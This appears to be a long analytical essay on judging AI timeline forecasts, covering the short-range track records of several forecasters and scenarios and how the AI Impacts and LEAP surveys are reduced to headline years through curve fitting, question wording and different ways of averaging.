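These figures assume that the results on different questions are independent. If every pair of results has a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts carry about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 29 forecasts are equivalent to 29/15, or about two, independent forecasts. Asking more questions hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is two in this case. This test needs 29 independent forecasts, so if the correlation is above 1/29, or about 3.4%, no number of forecasts is enough. The correlation for forecasts about AI is probably well above that level, since someone who underestimates the general pace of progress will be too low on most benchmarks.

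Even a large tournament may not show which of two groups of forecasters is better. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets its professional forecasters against AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which was enough to establish in one season that they were ahead.

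### Short-range scores for AI forecasters

Many people with no record on distant events have one on the next year or two. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts by several groups, and his own, against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off and AI experts were somewhat closer, but all three underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

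Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Its superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament or by doing very well on a public forecasting site. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

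| Quantity and date | Forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | about 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
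| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 |

Todd's figures in the first two rows were far too low, and most of the panel's were even lower. The panel's figures for the time horizon come from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether anyone will be able to grade a forecast of AGI in 2027. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Lee, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, so AI had nearly reached the year-end forecast before the survey closed. METR's estimate of about 4 hours for an early version of the same system would already exceed that forecast. On this question, the superforecasters were no further off than the experts.

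The largest surprise was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take years. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

Todd also stated intervals, and three of his five outcomes fell inside them. How bad that is depends on the intended width:

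| Intended coverage of each interval | Chance that a calibrated forecaster gets three or fewer out of five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 8% |

If these were 80% intervals, the result is compatible with good calibration. It is also provisional, because two of the three successes, on revenue and the time horizon, concern the end of 2026, and Todd wrote in October.

The five forecasts are also not independent. Todd says he erred partly because, in early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would lower every benchmark forecast. With a correlation of 0.5, the five forecasts carry less information than two independent ones would. They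 show that he misjudged one trend, a mistake he says he had corrected by the end of 2025, but they show almost nothing about whether his intervals are generally too narrow.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A different group of forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or the newsletter of its organiser, AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

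| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
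| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting values while the survey was open, SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%, so those forecasts were easier than they look. Even so, the medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The group did worse on effects outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by nearly half and overestimating public concern by a factor of about three.

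The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical and biological weapons and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to conclude anything.

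People in the group who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A good score for 2025 therefore does little to help a reader choose between these two views of the 2030s.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* is a scenario full of figures with specific dates, so its early chapters could be checked within a year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each quantity by its pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, shows roughly how this works. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI's reached that level by October, after six months, which is about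 a third of the predicted pace.

Overall, the authors put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They reached this figure by averaging over categories. The plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median gives 84%. The difference arises because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the category averages because their main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and their reason is sensible. Still, a forecaster who picks the averaging method after seeing the results has some room to choose the grade. (They chose the method that gave the lower one.)

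The prediction for METR's time horizon at 80% success has two grades because the published curve contained an error. The time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted a rise of 13.

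At 65% of the pace, the scenario's climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which shifts the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. By October 2026, the same group had a newer estimate of 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which Todd thought made *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he had scored.

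These grades measure speed and can't establish calibration, since a scenario has no probabilities. They also test the least controversial part of the scenario. The events of 2027 depend on AI greatly accelerating AI research, and the authors found this acceleration behind schedule at the end of 2025, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it started. Accurate revenue growth is weak evidence for the scenario's ending, because many people who expected that ending much later could have predicted the same growth.

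### Sixty-nine graded predictions and "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich has published an annual review of AI since 2018. In *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), he says he makes predictions each year and later grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The ten predictions from the 2025 edition did worse than average, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

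Sixty-nine predictions is well above the 29 in the calculation above, but the record can't show calibration because the predictions carry no probabilities. A 48% success rate would be almost perfect if the authors thought each prediction had an even chance, but would show bad overconfidence if they thought each had an 80% chance. The authors point out that most of their predictions concern unusual events, and that forecasting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

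The forecasters grade themselves but publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can disagree. In 2021, they predicted that a small model would match the best score on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as correct because a model scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. They gave partial credit to another prediction, that a generative AI company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." Both grades look generous, but changing them would lower the success rate only slightly.

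A strict threshold makes a miss informative. The 2025 edition predicted that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. People started buying through agents, but nobody could show that either threshold had been met, so the authors recorded a miss.

The last of the nine predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) has no threshold, although the report's own rules require a named event, a threshold and a deadline. It reads only "AGI 2027." Lee found no definition of AGI and no calculation behind the date, only the explanation that AI is advancing very fast. The LEAP panel, by contrast, has to imagine AI that outperforms the top tenth of human experts in non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much.

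Lee defends leaving AGI undefined on the grounds that nobody agrees on what it means, so whoever picks a definition largely decides the answer, and that the line may be more of a flourish for the series' tenth anniversary than a measurement. But readers will supply a definition if the authors don't. The Hong Kong financial news site etnet, in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, reported that the authors predict AI beyond the broad level of human intelligence. At the end of 2027, the authors could use a loose definition to say the forecast was right, critics could use a strict one to say it was wrong, and neither side could prove its case.

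### How the choice of forecasts sets the verdict

Whether AI forecasts seem to predict too much progress or too little depends on which ones are collected. Suppose AI scores 60% on a test at the end of the year, after a company founder had promised 90%, a panel of experts had given a median forecast of 30%, and a critic had said that AI would not pass 80%. Someone who collected founders' promises like this one would conclude that people exaggerate AI progress, while someone who collected panel medians would conclude that they underrate it. Someone who collected only the critic's forecasts would find no errors.

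Famous predictions usually have the form "AI will do this by that date". Such a prediction fails only if the event comes late. If the event comes two years early, the prediction still counts as a success, even though it was much too pessimistic. A scorecard of these predictions can therefore detect only excessive optimism. Dullaghan's collection of cultured-meat predictions had this bias.

Predictions that something will not happen have the opposite bias, because most big changes don't happen in any single year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. His summary in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* includes several negative results, for example that AI agents had not become reliable. It is easier to score well on such claims than on the State of AI Report's predictions. Marcus's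 claims could still be well founded, but the count of 16 isn't enough to establish that without an estimate of how many a cautious outsider would have got right.

The LEAP results are better evidence than a list of famous claims because a forecast of a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, can miss in either direction. But the results depend on who took part. Todd's panel was far too low on FrontierMath in 2026, while the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's analysis were right about the same benchmark in 2025. So the claim that forecasters underestimated AI is true of Todd's panel but largely untrue of the enthusiasts' benchmark forecasts.

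Scoring forecasts before they are due tends to catch those that were too low before those that were too high. The best score on a fixed benchmark can only rise, so if AI has already passed a December forecast by October, the forecast was certainly too low. A forecast that is too high still counts as "on track" until December. Todd scored several of his forecasts early, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may yet turn out too high. But early scoring can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, so his main conclusion about benchmarks still holds.

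### Does skill at short range carry over to decades?

Superforecasters have the best-documented skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is less than a year, and the study also implies that forecasts become less accurate further ahead. Professional economists' forecasts explain little of the variation in outcomes even a few years ahead.

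Their skill may not carry over between subjects either. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel had proved themselves mostly on geopolitics, where assuming that little will change is often a good starting point. Todd found that superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on 18 months of AI progress. Success in one year doesn't guarantee success in the next, even on the same subject. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025. She published new forecasts on her blog in January 2026, and by early March her figure for METR's 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

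Good records over five years or more are rare. The best-known one in AI belongs to Kokotajlo, who described the following five years in a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

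The post's accuracy is evidence of skill, because it made many specific claims that few people believed in 2021. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. As with the journalist's earliest forecast, readers know about the post because it turned out well, and nobody has counted the people who wrote similar posts and were wrong. Its successes also share a cause, since someone who correctly guessed in 2021 that larger language models would keep improving would have been right about many of the details.

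Predictions about human-level AI over several decades have a much worse record. The six predictions from before 1980 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection had all failed by 2010. But they were all about the same event and came from people who shared many assumptions, so their errors were correlated and they amount to one or two independent failures. That is enough to show that confident experts can be wrong about AI by decades, but too few to estimate how often.

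Long-range tournaments are meant to collect better evidence. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* describes one from 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting existential and catastrophic risks. Because many such questions take decades to settle, the organisers also rewarded participants for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This encourages people to share what they know, but a group with a common blind spot will reward explanations that share it.

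AI forecasting systems might be able to build a calibration record quickly. Their developers can restrict a system to information from before a past event, ask it for a forecast and compare the answer with what happened. They can repeat this as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do. In principle, a system trained only on texts written before 1990 could forecast the 2010s and build a long-range record in a week. It would need to be free of any later knowledge, which is hard to guarantee. Even then, thousands of forecasts about the same decades would depend on a small number of major developments.

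A forecaster who can't predict next year's benchmarks, or has never checked whether they can, gives readers less reason to believe their date for 2040. But the evidence doesn't support treating success with one-year forecasts as a measure of calibration over twenty years.

### What a reader can check without a record

A reader can start by checking how the forecaster defines the predicted event. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that something human-level might be two or three years away. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, a copy of the article that Todd later scored, quotes him as meaning that someone who talked to the system for an hour or so would find it "basically like a generally well educated human". That is a much less demanding standard than replacing the workforce, and people who repeat only the date omit this difference. Even a concrete definition can leave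 room for argument. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In the summer she decided that her prediction had clearly failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous.

Readers can also find errors in a forecaster's reasoning long before the outcome is known. In Epoch AI's analysis, some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, although the survey's notes implied that this was about the highest possible score. Many of those who underestimated Cybench hadn't extrapolated the benchmark's trend. A published model is easier to check than an intuition. The *AI 2027* group published both its model and its curve, so readers could discover that the two didn't match. Good reasoning doesn't guarantee a good date, but a forecaster who explains the calculation lets readers change one assumption and see how far the date moves.

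Consistency between related forecasts is another test that needs no outcome. If one event can't happen without another, the first can't be more likely than the second. Another of the State of AI Report's predictions for 2027 is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. If AGI means AI beyond the broad level of human intelligence, its arrival would almost certainly make this possible, so "AGI 2027" should be no more likely than an AI team with that ability. The report's specific one-year predictions have come true 48% of the time. A reader who treats the AI team prediction as typical of these should therefore give AGI in 2027 less than an even chance.

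Checking for consistency can expose a bad forecast, but a forecaster whose probabilities fit together perfectly can still be decades out. Disagreement between two forecasters may also be harder to test than it seems. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whose timelines are much longer. They differ largely over how well benchmark scores measure progress towards machines that can do everything. They could agree about every benchmark for the next two years, so a reader who wants to test them against each other would need to compare their predictions about something else, such as how much paid work AI will do.

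Willingness to bet shows whether a forecaster believes the stated probability. Someone who gives a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be glad to risk $60 to win $40, because the expected gain is $10. Someone who gives it 40% should be glad to take the other side. The two must first agree on what counts as human-level AI and who decides, and a forecaster's refusal to settle those terms is also useful evidence about the forecast.

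Refusing a bet is weaker evidence of what a forecaster believes than accepting one. A stake of $100 locked up for 20 years gives up about $165 in interest at 5% a year, so a sensible person may decline even favourable odds. People who expect AI to transform the economy or cause a catastrophe may also doubt that they could collect or enjoy their winnings. The sceptic can solve this by paying at the start, with the believer repaying a larger sum if the date passes without the event. A win would still be a single outcome, and it would not show whether the believer was right to say 70%, because they would win two times in five even if the event's true probability were 40%.

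## How surveys and panels are reduced to one year

A survey of AI researchers does not depend on one person's track record, and it includes people who would never have announced a date. It also produces thousands of numbers, which someone has to condense before newspapers can report them. The best-documented example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The third round, in October 2023, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and its result became known mainly as a single year, 2047.

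### Four steps from the answers to 2047

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reduces survey answers to a single year for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every other year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average passed 50% in 2047.

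The year 2047 is one point on an averaged curve, not the most common or median answer of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question. The same curve gives a 10% chance by 2027. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the survey's data and reports two more points on the curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110, so the middle 60% of the probability covers 79 years.

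### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts divided its respondents into two halves at random. One half gave the number of years until they would put the chance of a milestone at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave their probabilities that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. Both halves were describing points on the same kind of curve, so their answers should roughly agree. The median answers show that they don't. The second row covers full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people:

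| Milestone | Respondents who gave years (for 10%, 50% and 90%) | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For HLMI, the first group gave a 50% chance within 20 years. The second group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Changing only the form of the question moves the 50% date from 2043 to 2063.

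The vagueness of "every task" can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened with retail sales, a job everyone can picture. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% put the 50% date earlier than 2043.

After fitting and averaging, the HLMI date was 17 years away for the group asked one form of the question and 34 years away for the group asked the other. Grace and colleagues combined the groups and got 24 years, or 2047. Using only one form would have given a headline year of 2040 or 2057. Nobody knows which form comes closer to what the respondents believe, and they may not have had a settled belief before the survey.

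### Every task or every occupation

The choice of milestone matters even more. The averaged curve for full automation of labor reaches 50% in 2116, 69 years after the curve for HLMI does. Adamczewski quotes 2116, but his table, which applies the original method, gives 2110. With either date, the gap between the two milestones is more than 60 years.

The averaged forecasts give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but less than a 20% chance of full automation of labor by then. This gap is hard to defend, because a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instructions, because both definitions included an instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption.

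Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the difference. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question on full automation also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than someone who was thinking about "tasks" in general.

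The survey also asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If that pace continued, the median area would need another 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because a machine that matches people in a typical area of AI may still be far from matching them in all areas.

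### Fitting a curve to three points

Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, a family of right-skewed curves whose two adjustable parameters can match two points exactly but usually not three. For some respondents, the curve still comes close to all three answers. If a person gives 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, a gamma curve with a median of 20 puts the 10% and 90% dates at about 4.9 and 53 years.

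The fit is worse for a respondent who answers 10, 20 and 100 years. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 35 years instead of 100. By year 100 it gives near certainty, although the respondent gave a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait. Minimising squared differences in probability favours this curve because the difference between 90% and 100% is small on that scale. Adamczewski shows a real case in which the respondent gave 90% by 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

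Of all the choices made in turning the raw answers into the headline year, the choice of curve matters least. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, many individual fits improved, but the combined curve hardly moved. He developed the flexible curves and sells access to the software, which would be a reason for caution if he had found that they made a large difference.

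### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Two people's forecasts can be combined in more than one way, even when both give complete distributions. Suppose the forecaster from the running example, whose median is 6 years, has a more sceptical colleague whose median is 54 years. Both distributions are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.

One method is to average their probabilities for each year, as Grace and colleagues did:

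$$\bar F(t) = \tfrac12\left(F_1(t)+F_2(t)\right)$$

Two forecasts can be combined by averaging the probabilities at each year or by averaging the years at each probability. Forecaster A gives an 86% chance that the event happens within 18 years, and Forecaster B gives 14%. Those average to 50%, so averaging probabilities puts the combined 50% date at 18 years. A's own 50% date is 6 years and B's is 54, so averaging years puts it at 30.

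| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1.7 years | 6 years | 21.6 years |
| Second forecaster | 15 years | 54 years | 194 years |
| Average of probabilities | 2.6 years | 18 years | 126 years |
| Average of years | 8.3 years | 30 years | 108 years |

Averaging the two people's probabilities produces a very wide forecast, because it allows for either person being right. Averaging their years produces a forecast as narrow as each of theirs, with a median of 30. Averaging years makes sense if the two are making independent errors around the same answer, but less sense if they hold rival theories of AI progress, since a date in the middle may be unlikely under both.

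Averaging years doesn't work in the survey itself, because a few respondents gave such enormous numbers that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Extreme answers affect an average of probabilities much less, because every probability must be between 0% and 100%. If a third person joined the example and put the 50% date a million years away, the average of years would rise from 30 to more than 333,000, but the date from averaged probabilities would move only from 18 years to 56.

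Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year. He suspects, but hasn't proved, that taking the median year at each probability produces the same curve. This can be proved for an odd number of respondents. The median probability for a year is at least 50% exactly when most respondents have reached 50% by that year, which is also exactly when the median of their 50% dates is no later than that year. The same holds for any other probability. With an even number of respondents, the two methods can give different curves because the two middle answers are usually averaged. For the two people in the table, one method gives 18 years and the other 30. In a survey of hundreds, the two middle answers are normally so close that this doesn't matter.

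The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, so it gives a narrower forecast than the mean of probabilities, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones in the later years. It can also be unstable when opinion is polarised. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. If a few respondents moved from one cluster to the other, the median could move most of the distance between them, while the mean would barely change. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and says he chose it for convenience.

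Some forecasting researchers prefer to average the odds on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to extreme confidence. If one person says 10% and another moves from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the average based on odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The method fails on this survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% forces the combined probability to zero.

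### A combined date of 2073

Adamczewski regards tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pools the answers. More people had answered the question about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations to give the two equal weight. With medians and his flexible curves, the results are:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
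| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including occupations, because his method changes the 50% year very little when he applies it to either question alone. The period from the 20% to the 80% date shrinks from 79 years for HLMI to 55 years for the combination, even though pooling two groups that disagree should widen a forecast. This narrowing comes from taking medians and doesn't mean that the respondents were more certain.

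One objection to pooling is that the answers to the two questions differ so much that a date in between represents neither. Adamczewski considers the view that expert opinion on the subject is undefined because it changes with the wording. He replies that the original analysis had already pooled respondents who gave years with those who gave probabilities, although their answers also differed a great deal. This is a fair point about consistency, but the dates from those two groups differ by a factor of two, while 24 and 93 years differ by a factor of almost four. Weighting the questions equally is also a choice that the data can't justify. A pooled date is reasonable for someone who insists on one number, but giving both dates shows how much the answers depend on the question.

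His most confident recommendation is to show how much the respondents disagree. A quarter put the chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 below 1%, and a quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%.

The shaded band around the averaged curve in the original chart is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so its width mainly reflects the number of respondents. Casual readers could mistake it for the range of respondents' opinions. If individual probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of 1,714 of them has a standard error of less than one point, and the band extends about 1.7 points on either side. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is thinner in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more. According to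 Adamczewski, a band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

### Which year people repeated

Grace and colleagues give dates for both HLMI and full automation of labor in their abstract. To see which milestone others reported, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven of them gave a date for at least one milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

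Seven articles is a tiny sample, but other coverage also favors the HLMI date. VentureBeat used it in the headline *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also gives 2047 as the survey's median, although it warns that other wordings produce substantially different results. The HLMI date is earlier, more newsworthy and listed first in the survey paper's abstract, which could explain its popularity. Adamczewski suspects that presenting two results also makes it easier for readers to choose the one that fits their preconceptions.

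He proposes giving two points on the combined curve instead of the median. In his short version, experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. This is still a simplification, because no respondent answered a question about either year, but it shows in one sentence that the forecast covers decades.

For people who want something even simpler, he suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This simplifies too much, because readers can't tell from "most likely" that the interval covers only 60% of the probability, and the wording leaves out the one-in-five chance of an earlier date.

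*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) already used two points to summarise a survey from 2012 and 2013, giving a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The summary shows how late the date might be but has no matching figure for how early.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, the 50% year for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the year for automating all occupations to 2098.

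| Survey | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio puts the 2022 forecast for HLMI at 2059, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do. The gap between the milestones has narrowed to 56 years, but the survey's organisers still can't explain it.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found its respondents through academic venues and those companies now publish less there.

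The answers were also about 21 months old when they appeared. Respondents named 2042 when it was 18 years away, before any of the progress of 2025 and 2026, but a reader who sees that year in a news report from autumn 2026 could easily take it to be what researchers think now.

A second survey from the same winter shows how much the result depends on who answers. Epoch AI reports that half of AI Digest's 421 forecasters, most of whom had found that survey online, expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. AI Impacts contacted people because they had published research, and its survey, taken within weeks of AI Digest's, gave 2042. The two surveys calculated their results differently, but that is unlikely to account for the twelve-year gap.

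### The LEAP panel's 2050

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI. The experts first gave the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 80%, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. A headline saying "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out that condition.

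The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

On these figures there is a 40% chance by 2050, another 40% between then and 2100, and 20% for later or never. As in the running example with a 10% chance of "never", the unconditional median is later than the conditional one. It is the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$. That year depends on the rest of the distribution. For example, if the conditional forecast rose in a straight line from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, the unconditional median would be in 2057 or 2058.

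The figure of 40% is approximate, because the median of a product isn't generally the product of the medians. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panellist | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Resulting chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 27%. If A and C swapped their answers in the second column, the last column would be 86%, 40% and 6%, with a median of exactly 40%. This second pattern seems more realistic, because people who consider AGI likely this century probably also expect it sooner. So 40% should not be far off, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

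A panel median also hides disagreement, because it can fall between two groups of experts and describe neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey of the same panel, a quarter of the experts gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

### Dates for different kinds of AGI

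The panel's definition of AGI also requires a system to outperform the top tenth of experts in non-physical work. Because the question depends on most panellists agreeing, forecasters are predicting when the argument about AGI will be settled, which could be years after the first system that could fairly be called AGI.

Metaculus asks about more specific achievements. Participants enter full distributions, and the site displays a median. In July 2026 its list of questions showed August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. The weaker system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game quickly. The stronger one must also pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. Both questions ask for the date of a public announcement.

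"AGI by 2028", "AGI by 2032" and "AGI by 2050" can therefore all accurately report a published median. Someone could consistently accept all three, since a system that passes a set of tests might still be worse at law than most lawyers. Conversely, software that surpassed every office professional might be unable to assemble a model car, so Metaculus's stronger milestone is not simply an easier version of the panel's.

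Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore falls in the three-to-five-year group, which suggests a date between 2029 and 2031. That is about two decades before the LEAP experts' year, though a small online survey and a selected panel would probably differ somewhat even with the same definition.

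### What a headline median is good for

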